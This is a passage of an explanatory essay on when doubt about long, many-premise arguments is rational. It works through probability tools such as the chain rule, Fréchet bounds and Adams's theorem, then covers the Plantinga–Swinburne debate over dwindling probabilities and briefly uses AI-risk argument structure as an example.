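# Arguments with many unusual premises: why they are doubted, and when the doubt is rational

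## Many-premise arguments and the discount they meet

People tend to give little weight to an argument that needs many premises, and even less when the premises are strange to them. They react this way to business plans, detectives' theories and forecasts of war. The reaction can be good reasoning or prejudice, and the difference is easiest to see in an ordinary case.

Ana tells her brother Ben that her new kitchen will be ready by Christmas. She has four premises:

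1. The council will approve the plans by September.
2. If the council approves them by then, the builder will start in October.
3. If the builder starts in October, the building work will be over by early December.
4. If the building work is over by early December, the kitchen will be ready by Christmas.

Ben agrees that each of these is likely. The council is usually prompt and the builder has a good reputation, so he would put each of the four at about 80%. He still wouldn't plan on cooking Christmas dinner in that kitchen. His views are consistent, because even when each of four things is likely, it can easily be unlikely that all four will happen.

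A *premise* is a claim that a speaker gives as a reason, and the *conclusion* is the claim that the reasons support. Ana has four premises and one conclusion. Her argument is *valid*, which means, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, that its form alone rules out a false conclusion whenever all the premises are true. Anyone who gave all four premises a probability of 1 would therefore have to give the conclusion a probability of 1. A valid argument can still have false premises. For example, it is valid to argue that all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A *sound* argument is a valid one whose premises are true.

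Ben's 80% is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* puts it. A *conjunction* is the claim that several things are all true, and it can never be more probable than its least probable part. If Ben gives 0.64 to "the council approves on time and the builder starts in October", that is a credence in a conjunction. *Conditional probability*, written P(B|A), is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true:

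P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The probability that the builder starts on time, given the council's approval, is therefore 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. Ana's "if" premises are best read this way. Ben's 80% for the second premise is his credence that the builder will start on time, supposing that the council has approved. His credence that the whole chain holds is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41.

### Three questions behind "I doubt it"

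When Ben says he doubts it, he could have any of three questions in mind. One is how probable it is that all the premises are true, which he has just put at 0.41.

The conclusion can be more probable than the premises taken together, because Ana's plan is not the only way to get a kitchen by Christmas. The council might approve late and the builder might make up the time. This is an *alternative route*, a way for the conclusion to be true even if a stated premise is false. Suppose Ben thinks there is still a 10% chance of a finished kitchen if some part of the plan fails. His credence in the conclusion is then 0.41 + (0.59 × 0.10), or about 0.47. If that chance were 50%, his credence would be about 0.70, and he would have to call the conclusion likely even though he doubted the argument as much as before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about flawed arguments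 in general, that finding a flaw does not justify rejecting the conclusion.

How far the argument should change a listener's mind depends on where the listener started. Suppose that before Ana spoke, Ben knew only that building projects overrun, and gave the whole chain a probability of 0.2. By the same arithmetic, his credence in the conclusion was 0.28. Ana then shows him the council's timetable and the builder's diary, and he ends up at 0.47. He still doubts the conclusion, but the argument has raised his credence by 19 percentage points. A friend who had seen both documents a week earlier would also be at 0.47 and would also tell Ana "I doubt it", but her argument would not have changed the friend's credence.

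Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, build a theory of argument on this third question, under the slogan "argumentation is learning". On their account the success of an argument depends on its logical form, on the strength of the evidence for its premises, and on what the listener believed beforehand. Ben's sums follow a standard rule for learning that stops short of certainty, Jeffrey conditionalization. Write E for "all four premises hold" and X for the conclusion, and let P be Ben's credences before the conversation and P′ his credences after it:

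P′(X) = P(X|E) × P′(E) + P(X|not E) × P′(not E)

The rule has problems when listeners learn an "if" statement, as most of Ana's premises are. Eva and Hartmann therefore propose a more general rule, under which listeners change their credences to fit what they have learned but otherwise keep them as close as possible to their old ones.

An argument can also persuade someone without teaching them any new fact about the world. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a problem for the textbook rule of updating, which allows no change of credence without new evidence. People don't see everything that follows from what they already believe, so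 "you have told me nothing new" is a weaker reply to an argument than it sounds.

### Length and unfamiliarity

The *discount* is the amount by which someone's credence in a conclusion falls short of what the argument would warrant if they accepted its premises and reasoning. If Ben accepted Ana's premises outright, his credence would be 1. It is 0.47, so his discount is 0.53. That discount is reasonable, since all of it follows from doubts he had good reason to hold.

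Part of Ben's discount is a *length discount*, which is due to the number of premises or steps. If the argument had only the first premise, with the same 10% for alternative routes, Ben would have given the conclusion a probability of 0.82, a discount of 0.18. The three further premises account for the other 0.35.

Now suppose Ana adds that a machine Ben has never heard of will print the cabinets on site. The argument still has four premises, but his credence in the fourth drops from 0.8 to 0.5 before he learns anything about how well such machines work, and his credence in the conclusion drops from 0.47 to 0.33. That further drop of 0.14 is an *unfamiliarity discount*, the part of the discount due to premises being strange to the listener.

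"Unfamiliar" describes a relation between a claim and a person. A joiner who uses the machine every week would find Ana's fourth premise dull, but that familiarity doesn't change the premise's chance of being true. A win on one particular lottery ticket is a familiar idea but very improbable, and many adults have never heard that Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun. In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that military planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints the passage. In Schelling's account, a contingency that planners haven't considered looks strange to them, so they judge it improbable and continue not to think about it. Strangeness can still be evidence against a claim, for instance when Ben would almost certainly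 have heard of cabinet-printing machines if they worked, but that inference needs its own support.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends both discounts in its *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He worries about conclusions that depend on a long chain of propositions. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson lists ten propositions and gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. If the right probability for even one were 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked a condition that improbable, his result would be completely off. Karnofsky also follows a habit he calls "regression to normality," by which the stranger an argument's implications are, the stronger its support must be before he takes it seriously. This habit concerns strange conclusions,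 though strange premises usually come with them.

Karnofsky also acknowledges that he may see no problem with someone's reasoning and still place little weight on it. Failing to find a flaw does little to change his mind, but reducing the uncertainty behind the argument would. However, he is writing about decisions. He limits how much a speculative argument can influence what he does, whichever way it points, but he doesn't turn a speculative probability into a tiny one. So someone who gives an argument little weight in this sense may not think its conclusion is unlikely, and people who argue with them about probabilities can miss the disagreement.

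The length discount is awkward to apply because nobody can say exactly how many premises an argument has. Ana could merge her second and third premises into the single premise that if the council approves by September, the building work will be over by early December. She would then have three premises, the merged one would deserve a probability of 0.64, and the chain would still come out at 0.41. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the point with a shopper called Mary. The prediction that she will buy something at the supermarket sounds nearly certain when we say she will do so if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. The same prediction sounds doubtful when we say she will do so only if she has money, and has some need, and the shop is open. The post also quotes Karnofsky conceding, in 2011, that any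 prediction can be rephrased to sound like the product of endless conjunctions. A listener who discounts an argument by counting its stated premises is therefore responding partly to the speaker's phrasing.

Speakers also leave many premises unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The median argument had five premises and the longest had fifteen. For 76% of the 1,943 conclusions, the argument needed at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts but left out around 40% of their definitions and value judgements. The counts depend on how the models divided up the speech, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196. If Ana had left her fourth premise unstated,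 as people do in conversation, her argument would have sounded shorter but been no more probable.

### What would make a discount rational

A discount is rational when it follows from the listener's evidence and leads to accurate credences. It is a bias when it is predictably too large or too small. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. If Ana's kitchen is ready on time, a neighbour's credence of 0.6 was more accurate than Ben's 0.47, and if it isn't, Ben's was more accurate.

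The outcome of one kitchen plan can't show who reasons better. But suppose Ben hears a hundred plans like Ana's and gives each a 0.47 probability of success. If about 47 succeed, his discount was the right size for plans of that sort. If 70 succeed, he has been doubting too much, and if 20 do, he has been too easily persuaded. Either error would be a bias rather than bad luck, because someone who knew the record could have predicted its direction. A forged letter from the council, by contrast, might leave Ben badly wrong about one kitchen without making him unreasonable.

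Requiring only that a listener's credences be consistent with one another is too weak a standard. Bayesians are philosophers and statisticians who treat belief as a matter of credences and rules for changing them, and the subjective school among them permits any consistent starting credences. A listener could give every unfamiliar premise a one-in-a-million chance, calculate correctly from there, and break none of that school's rules. Objective Bayesians add that people should spread their credence evenly over certain possibilities unless they have a reason not to, but that principle has long been controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We therefore also need to judge credences by their accuracy, and by that standard the listener's credences can prove too low if enough strange premises turn out to be true.

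An argument's length and its unfamiliarity should be judged separately, because errors about the two can cancel. Someone who forgets to multiply the premises' probabilities will discount too little for length. If the same person also distrusts anything new, they may end up with a sensible-looking credence in a long, unfamiliar argument, but they will be too confident in a long argument whose premises are familiar.

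### Why AI catastrophe is the usual example

People have argued most about the claim that advanced AI could cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a catastrophe would happen at most once, so counting outcomes does not help in assessing the claim.

By 2011, the dispute was already partly about the shape of the argument. That year Karnofsky discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research group working on the danger. In the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky objects that Tallinn's view needs "just one more assumption", and Tallinn replies that the danger could come about in many ways, all of which need thought. Karnofsky's summary, reproduced in the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major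 SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, was that they disagreed less about computer science than about how people would behave and about philosophy, including "how to deal with conjunctions".

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, grants that critics are right to object to very specific scenarios with "lots of burdensome details", and responds by laying out several separate paths to disaster. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses AI to illustrate both kinds of model. Joseph Carlsmith models catastrophe as requiring six conditions to hold at once, while Nate Soares models it as something that any one of several conditions could cause. The entry adds that both models are simplifications, since a disaster might result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

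Existential risk was the most polarized topic among the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues compared. Optimists' and pessimists' conclusions about it were incompatible in 82% of pairs, against 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The disagreements were mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less often about present facts, so a doubtful listener can't settle many of them by looking something up. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so a listener who distrusts long arguments on principle has almost as much reason to distrust the optimistic ones.

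## How doubt accumulates across premises

Ana has invited six relatives to Christmas dinner. She and Ben will be at the table too, and she owns seven chairs, so she tells Ben that she will have to borrow one. Her argument has six premises, one for each relative: Clara will come, David will come, and so on. The argument is valid, because if all six premises are true, there will be eight people and only seven chairs. Ben thinks each relative is 90% likely to come. The probability that all six will come could still be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on what might keep them away.

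### One set of premises, three answers

Suppose the relatives' reasons for staying away have nothing to do with one another. Clara might catch a cold, and David might have to work. Ben then learns nothing about David from hearing that Clara has set off. Premises like these are *independent*, so Ben can multiply their probabilities. The chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

Suppose instead that all six have seats on the same train. The train has a 90% chance of running, and nothing else could stop them. Either everyone comes or nobody does, so the probability that all six come is 0.9.

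Or suppose that their grandmother is ill. There is a 60% chance that she will need company on Christmas Day, and if she does, the six will draw lots and the loser will stay with her. Each of them again has a 10% chance of missing dinner. But only one person can lose the draw, so no two of them will be absent together. The chance that somebody is missing is therefore 60%, and the probability that all six come is only 0.4.

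The *chain rule* gives the right answer every time:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

A longer list works the same way. Each new factor is the probability of the next premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. For the six relatives, the factors are:

| What keeps people away | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected reasons | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
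| One train | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Grandmother | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If Clara arrives on the shared train, the train must have run, so the other five are certain to come. If the worry is instead that someone will stay with the grandmother, each arrival makes it a little likelier that this person is among those still missing, so each successive factor is smaller.

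Most real premises share some sources of doubt but not all. Suppose there is a 5% chance of snow heavy enough to keep everyone at home, and that without snow each relative has a separate chance of about 5% of staying away. Each is still 90% likely to come. The probability that all six come is about 0.69, well above the 0.53 Ben would get by treating each relative's attendance as independent.

If Ben knows only the separate probabilities, and nothing about how the premises are connected, the most he can do is set limits. For premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, these limits are the *Fréchet bounds*, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

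p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all are true) ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

If the left-hand side comes out negative, the lower limit is 0. The grandmother case sits exactly on that limit, since 5.4 − 5 = 0.4, and the train case sits on the upper one. Here is what happens to the limits as premises at 0.9 pile up:

| Premises at 0.9 | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
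| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The right-hand column stays at 0.9 however many premises Ana adds at that probability, because they could all be true or false together. The left-hand column drops to zero at ten premises, because by then the separate doubts add up to 1. With a longer list, the conjunction can therefore be very improbable, but the separate probabilities alone don't guarantee that it is.

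### How much doubt a valid argument can pass on

Ben's real interest is in the chair. The philosopher Ernest Adams is closely associated with a theorem about how far doubt about premises can carry over to a conclusion. Call the *uncertainty* of a claim 1 minus its probability, and write it U. If the premises A₁ to Aₙ entail the conclusion C, then

U(C) ≤ U(A₁) + U(A₂) + … + U(Aₙ)

Because the argument is valid, C can be false only if at least one premise is false. So U(C) is no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate uncertainties, because the sum counts each case once for every premise that is false in it.

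In Ana's case the uncertainties add up to 0.6, so Ben must give her conclusion about the borrowed chair a probability of at least 0.4. If he gives each of her six premises a probability of 0.9 and sees that the argument is valid, he can't put the conclusion at 0.2. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) illustrates the central step with a matchbox and two broken matches, one 0.9 and the other 0.8 of the length of the box. Laid lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7 of its length, because their combined length is 1.7 times that of the box. In the same way, if two claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true must be at least 0.7. Edgington credits Adams with first recognising the importance of the result for valid arguments, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces the theorem itself to Patrick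 Suppes in 1966.

The guarantee is strong when an argument has few premises. Someone who is 99% sure of each of two premises must be at least 98% sure of what follows from them. With many premises, the guarantee can disappear. The standard example is a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. It is almost certain that ticket 1 won't win, and the same is true of every other ticket, yet together these claims entail that no ticket will win, which is false. Edgington calls this problem "conjunctivitis".

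Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state a partial converse of the theorem. If the conclusion needs every premise, the premises' probabilities can always be related in a way that makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or makes its probability zero if that sum exceeds 1. With ten premises that each have an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion's probability can therefore be zero. Arguments with two, three or four premises, which are typical of textbooks, rarely lead from probable premises to a very improbable conclusion.

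The worst cases, though, involve an extreme failure of independence between the premises, as Adams and Levine point out. In the grandmother case, for example, the absence of any one relative guarantees that the other five will come. People who offer several premises usually don't have such a connection in mind. The theorem is best read as a limit on how much Ben may doubt the conclusion, and he should usually doubt it less than that.

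The limit can be tighter for "if" premises. Adams and Levine note that when someone's confidence in an "if" premise is a conditional probability, the conclusion's minimum probability can be a product instead of 1 minus a sum. For Ana's kitchen, addition would have guaranteed only 0.2, while Ben got 0.41 by multiplying.

### Premises the conclusion can do without

Suppose Ana owns six chairs instead of seven, so she has to borrow one if at least five of the six relatives come. She can offer Ben the same six premises, each still 90% likely, but no single premise is essential any more. The conclusion fails only if two or more relatives are missing. The six chances of absence add up to 0.6, and each failure involves at least two absences, so the probability of failure is at most 0.6/2, or 0.3. The guaranteed minimum probability of her conclusion rises from 0.4 to 0.7. If the relatives' attendance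 is independent, the probability rises from about 0.53 to about 0.89.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a general version of this sum, which weights each premise's uncertainty by how essential the premise is. The uncertainty counts in full if the argument needs the premise, by half if the argument can lose the premise as long as it keeps a particular other one, and not at all if the premise is irrelevant. For example, if Ana also mentions that her cousin in Australia will probably telephone, Ben can doubt that without doubting anything about chairs.

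Adams and Levine apply the idea to a telephone survey. Suppose it produces 1,000 answers of the form "this person is a Democrat", each with a 2% chance of being wrong. The uncertainties add up to 20, which is more than 1, so the premises guarantee no minimum probability for the conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats. The conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.2, even if the errors are correlated. The large number of premises is therefore a good reason to doubt only the first conclusion.

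Premises can also corroborate one another. Adams and Levine consider ten items and a report, for each of the 45 possible pairs, that the two items are the same. The items could be ten signatures in an archive, which an expert compares two at a time. The conclusion is that one person wrote all ten. If each report has an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as 0.5 as far as logic alone is concerned. But if the errors are independent, and all the ways of dividing the signatures among writers were equally likely beforehand, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most about 0.02, even if each report has only a two-in-three chance of being right. It is this low because the conclusion is false only if at least nine of the reports are wrong.

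Forty-five unreliable premises can therefore make a strong case. Most of its strength comes from assuming that the expert's errors are independent, an empirical claim that logic alone can't establish. An expert who knew in advance what the archive hoped to find might make all 45 errors for the same reason. Shared doubt helped Ana because she needed every relative to come, but it would weaken the archive's case, which depends on the reports' errors being independent.

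### Other ways for the conclusion to be true

Go back to seven chairs and unconnected reasons for staying away. As with the kitchen, there is an alternative route to the conclusion, because somebody might bring a friend. With A for "all six come" and C for "Ana has to borrow a chair", Ben's sum is

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

If all six come, she certainly needs the chair, so P(C|A) is 1. Suppose there is still a 30% chance that extra guests will fill the table if anyone is missing. Ben's credence in the conclusion is then (1 × 0.53) + (0.3 × 0.47), or about 0.67.

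A conclusion can still be probable when its premises are unlikely to all be true, because it may be true even if some of them are false. *Degradation in Probability Logic* (Wallmann and Kleiter 2014) gives the full range of probabilities the conclusion can have. Suppose three premises have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.8 if all three hold. With no further information, the conclusion's probability can lie anywhere between 0.52 and 0.87. If we add a fourth premise at 0.8 and keep the conclusion at 0.8 if all four hold, the range widens to 0.36 to 0.91 by their formula. With enough doubtful premises, it stretches from 0 to 1. So an argument of this kind tends to become uninformative as it gets longer, but it doesn't become evidence against its conclusion.

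To show that a conclusion is improbable, a critic has to show both that the premises are unlikely to all be true and that the conclusion would be unlikely if they weren't. If the premises of a valid argument have only a 0.1 probability of all being true, but the conclusion would have an even chance otherwise, the conclusion's overall probability is 0.55.

The second job is trivial when the conclusion is itself the conjunction of the premises, because the two then have the same probability. If Ana had claimed that all six relatives would come, a single absence would have made her wrong. Detailed plans and predictions are usually like this. Whether one failed premise would make a person wrong often depends on how precisely they stated the conclusion.

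A defender also can't rescue a conclusion just by mentioning that there may be other routes to it. Ben's 0.3 needs a basis, such as how often his relatives have brought friends. It can also change depending on why A is false. If the problem is the shared train, nobody comes, and one extra guest would make no difference. A problem that makes all the premises false at once may well rule out the other routes too.

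### Splitting a premise into parts

Ana could split the single premise "Clara will come" into five: Clara will wake up well, find her ticket, get to the station, catch the train and find the house. If Clara has a 90% chance of coming, the five steps need conditional probabilities averaging about 0.98. Ben may feel that nobody can be 98% sure of such things and give each step 0.9. Clara's chance of coming to dinner then falls to 0.59, although nothing about Clara has changed.

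The effect grows with the number of parts. If a claim whose correct probability is 0.9 is divided into 24 steps that must all succeed, someone who treats the steps as independent and gives each a seemingly generous 0.95 will end up at about 0.29. They would have to give each step about 0.996 to reach 0.9. Many people hesitate to state such an extreme number, so a speaker can make a claim look much more doubtful by dividing it into many steps. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls errors of this sort in real forecasts the "multiple-stage fallacy."

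Conditional probabilities can easily be that high. If a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the probability that the first hundred beans drawn are all blue is 1/3. The hundred premises, one for each bean, depend on a single uncertain fact, the colour of the beans in the jar. Once the first bean turns out blue, every later bean is certain to be blue. Multiplying 1/3 by itself a hundred times wrongly treats the draws as independent and gives about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

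The same arithmetic can also exaggerate a danger. Someone who wants a project to look hopeless can list 24 things that might go wrong, give each a 5% chance, treat them as independent, and conclude that there is a 71% chance of at least one happening. If most of them share a cause, that figure is far too high.

Dividing a claim into parts is still useful, because it often brings out doubts that a single sentence had hidden. People tend to overestimate the probability of a conjunction when they don't consider its parts separately. A listener who hears only "everyone will be there" might put the probability at 90%, then lower it to 53% after thinking about the relatives one by one. If Ben divides the same claim in two ways and gets different answers, at least one of his conditional probabilities is wrong, and he can't tell which by counting steps.

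### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion have disagreed about these points. Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher, argues from historical evidence that the central claims of Christianity are probably true. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher and also a Christian, thinks no such argument can be strong enough to justify Christian belief, which in his view needs a direct source in the work of the Holy Spirit. In *Why Necessary?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga (2000) sets out a historical case in six steps and gives each step a probability he considers generous. Each probability is conditional on background knowledge and all the earlier steps.

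| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 0.9 |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings could sensibly extend to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of his teachings is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The lowest figures multiply to 0.21. Using the middle of each range, Plantinga gets 0.35. He admits that precise numbers are "ludicrous" here and uses them only to guide vaguer judgements. He concludes that someone with only this evidence should be agnostic. He calls the difficulty the *principle of dwindling probabilities*. People who argue this way tend to establish that a step is probable, then add it to what they know as if it were certain, when they should multiply the probabilities.

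That warning is sound. Plantinga also avoids the mistake of treating the steps as independent by using the chain rule with conditional probabilities throughout. He acknowledges that his result is a minimum, and uses the example of a party to explain why. Paul has a 90% chance of being there, and Eleonore has a 90% chance of being there if Paul is, so her chance is at least 81%. It could be higher, because she might come without him.

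The number of steps in Plantinga's own list depends on how one counts them. The last step stands for five further propositions, among them that Jesus founded a church and that God has preserved it from error. To keep things simple, Plantinga gives the first four a joint probability of 1, so all the doubt in that step comes from the fifth, that this church teaches the central Christian claims. The product of the probabilities is therefore the same whether one counts six steps or ten.

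Some of the disagreement is about the standard for belief rather than the length of the argument, and Plantinga's standard is very high. In *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), his reply to Swinburne's review of the book, he says that if the forecast gives a 90% chance of rain, a clear-thinking person will believe only that rain is very likely, not that it will rain. By that standard, even an argument with a single premise of probability 0.9 would fall short. He allows that Swinburne may have enough for something weaker than belief, a commitment to live as a Christian in the hope that Christianity is true.

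### Swinburne's reply

Swinburne (2004) begins *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* by pointing out that the central Christian claims might be true even if some of the six steps were false. For example, God might have raised Jesus to endorse the teaching of the church Jesus founded rather than Jesus's own teaching. Swinburne doesn't think this very probable, but the total has to include its probability, along with that of every other route to the conclusion. As Swinburne says, Plantinga had acknowledged this point, but he made no use of it. The reply shows that 0.35 is too low an estimate of the conclusion's probability, but not by how much, because Swinburne doesn't estimate the probabilities of the other routes.

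Swinburne's next objection is that the same reasoning would threaten any long argument in history or science. A page of a serious biography of Julius Caesar may contain dozens of statements. The probability that all of them are true can't be greater than the probability that the first one is, yet on many such pages every statement is very probable on the author's evidence. Biola University's *problem of dwindling probabilities* gives an example from astronomy. To conclude that Cygnus X-1 is a black hole, astronomers need several hypotheses, including that it is about nine miles across and that nothing else, such as a neutron star, could produce what they observe. If each hypothesis were 90% probable, multiplying the probabilities would soon give an unimpressive figure, but most astronomers think that Cygnus X-1 probably is a black hole.

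Swinburne illustrates how a long conjunction can stay probable with a batch of 100 widgets, from which a random sample of 90 all turn out to be red. He thinks 0.9 is a reasonable probability that all 100 are red. This is a conjunction of ten further claims, one for each remaining widget, so the probability of each claim given the earlier ones must average about 0.99. It can be that high because each red widget is evidence that the next is red. If every possible number of red widgets was equally likely at the start, the probability that all 100 are red is 91/101, almost exactly Swinburne's figure.

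These examples refute a general rule that long arguments can't make their conclusions very probable, but they don't show that the steps in the historical case for Christianity are like the widgets. Plantinga gave the resurrection 0.6 to 0.8 because experts disagree about it, and a reader who shares that judgement won't change it because of the widget example. Swinburne more or less accepts this, saying that everything depends on the details and that critics should attack those instead of relying on a principle.

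### Evidence for a later step can raise an earlier one

The most important reply is that evidence for the conclusion can arrive later and raise the probability of both the conclusion and the premises. Suppose a rail strike leads Ben to give the trains only a 50% chance of running, and he thinks that if they do run, Clara has an 80% chance of catching hers. The probability that she comes by train is 0.4. Then a neighbour reports seeing Clara step off a train at the local station, a report that is 100 times more likely if she came by train than if she didn't. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new ones. The odds that Clara came by train rise from 2:3 to 200:3, a probability of about 0.985. The probability that the trains are running also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.988.

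Clara's arrival entails that the trains ran, so it cannot be more probable than their running, and it is still a little less probable. But her arrival is now far more probable than the trains' running was before the neighbour spoke. The early figure of 0.5 did not limit how confident Ben could later become, because evidence about the last link in the chain also raised the probability of the first.

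In a later book, Swinburne starts with a probability of one half that God exists, based on natural theology (arguments from general features of the world). He then adds the historical evidence about Jesus's life and the reports of the resurrection. He argues that, on all this evidence, the existence of God, the incarnation and the resurrection are jointly more probable than the existence of God was at the start. He agrees that if all the evidence had been included from the beginning, adding claims could only have lowered the probability.

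Timothy and Lydia McGrew raised a similar objection in the journal *Philosophia Christi*. Timothy McGrew's *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004) opened the exchange, Plantinga replied in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and the McGrews answered him in *On the historical argument* (2006). Lydia McGrew's *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018) sums up their case that Plantinga confused a *prior* probability, the one before the specific evidence, with a *posterior* probability, the one after it. In their view, he took a probability for God's existence that left out the testimony for the resurrection and used it to limit how probable the resurrection could be once that testimony was included.

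Whether this is fair depends on what Plantinga's background knowledge contains. He describes it as everything we know apart from theism, and Swinburne takes him to include all the evidence from the start. The multiplication is correct whether or not the historical evidence is included. If it is, the first probability must reflect that evidence too, but Plantinga introduces this probability by discussing Swinburne's separate case for God's existence. If it isn't, the result is not the probability of the conclusion given the historical evidence, which is what the historical argument is about. On either reading, an estimate of the first step that leaves out the evidence for the later ones can't set an upper limit on the conclusion's probability.

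Another philosopher, Thomas Crisp, tried to repair Plantinga's argument in 2009. As Lydia McGrew reports it, Crisp accepts that a claim's prior probability does not generally limit how probable evidence can make it. But the resurrection, understood as a supernatural act, entails that some god exists, so the evidence for the resurrection can make it very probable only if that evidence also makes a god's existence very probable. Crisp doubts that it does, because he finds it hard to say how likely such evidence would be if there were a god of some unspecified kind. Even if the evidence were twice as likely if a god exists as if none does, it would raise a prior of 0.5 for a god's existence only to 0.67.

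McGrew replies that a likelihood ratio can be very large even when its parts are hard to estimate separately. In McGrew's example, someone who has never heard of Croatia gets an e-mail about philosophy from a man who says he lives there. She would be right to conclude at once that he exists and has written to her, even though she has no idea how probable such an e-mail is given only that some Croatian exists. By Crisp's method, she should instead keep her low prior for the existence of Croatians and doubt that the man is real. If such an e-mail would hardly ever turn up unless a Croatian had written it, it is strong evidence that a Croatian exists, however rarely Croatians write to strangers.

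The example shows that Crisp's difficulty isn't enough by itself to make the evidence weak, but it can't establish that the evidence for the resurrection is as good as an e-mail. For that, McGrew relies on arguments in other works that the disciples' testimony would be enormously improbable if only natural causes were at work. Starting from even odds, a likelihood ratio of 2 gives a probability of 0.67, a ratio of 5 gives 0.83 and a ratio of 100 gives 0.99. The two sides disagree about which ratio is nearest the truth, which depends on ancient testimony and what could explain it. The number of steps between God's existence and Christian doctrine now has little to do with their disagreement.

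### When length alone justifies doubt

If the evidence stays the same, adding a premise to an argument never makes it more probable that all the premises are true, and it makes this less probable unless the new premise is certain given the others. So Ben should think it no more likely that all six relatives will come than that the first five will. This rule applies only when one list of premises contains the other, so it doesn't show that a ten-premise argument about trains is weaker than a three-premise argument about the weather.

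An argument's length justifies doubt about its conclusion only if several other conditions hold. Each premise must be open to some real doubt even if the earlier ones are true. If all the doubts are about one train, the sixth premise adds no doubt beyond the first. The conclusion must need every premise, as it did when Ana had seven chairs but not when she had six. It must also be unlikely that the conclusion is true for some other reason. Finally, Ben must have judged each step on all his evidence, including any that bears directly on later steps or on the conclusion.

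When those conditions hold and no step has a conditional probability above 0.9, seven steps are enough to bring the conjunction below one half. If the limit is 0.95, it takes 14 steps, and if it is 0.99, it takes 69. So a listener who knows only that an argument has ten steps can't tell how much to doubt it. He also needs to know roughly how often steps of that kind hold when the earlier ones have held. For builders' timetables, past records may supply a figure. Where there is no record, he has to examine the steps themselves.

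## Undetected errors, selected arguments and prior doubt

Suppose Ben does go through a long argument line by line, and he accepts every premise and sees no gap between one line and the next. He can still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because he knows he sometimes misses mistakes.

David Hume made this point in the section *Of scepticism with regard to reason* of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He says that people can make mistakes in applying the rules of mathematics, even though the rules themselves are certain. Anyone who reaches a result should therefore consider how often their reasoning has gone wrong before and how intricate the question is. A mathematician trusts a new proof a little more each time he goes over it, more still when his friends approve it, and most when scholars generally accept it. Merchants lay out long accounts in a way that makes the total more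 trustworthy than the accountant's skill alone would make it.

### How small risks of error add up

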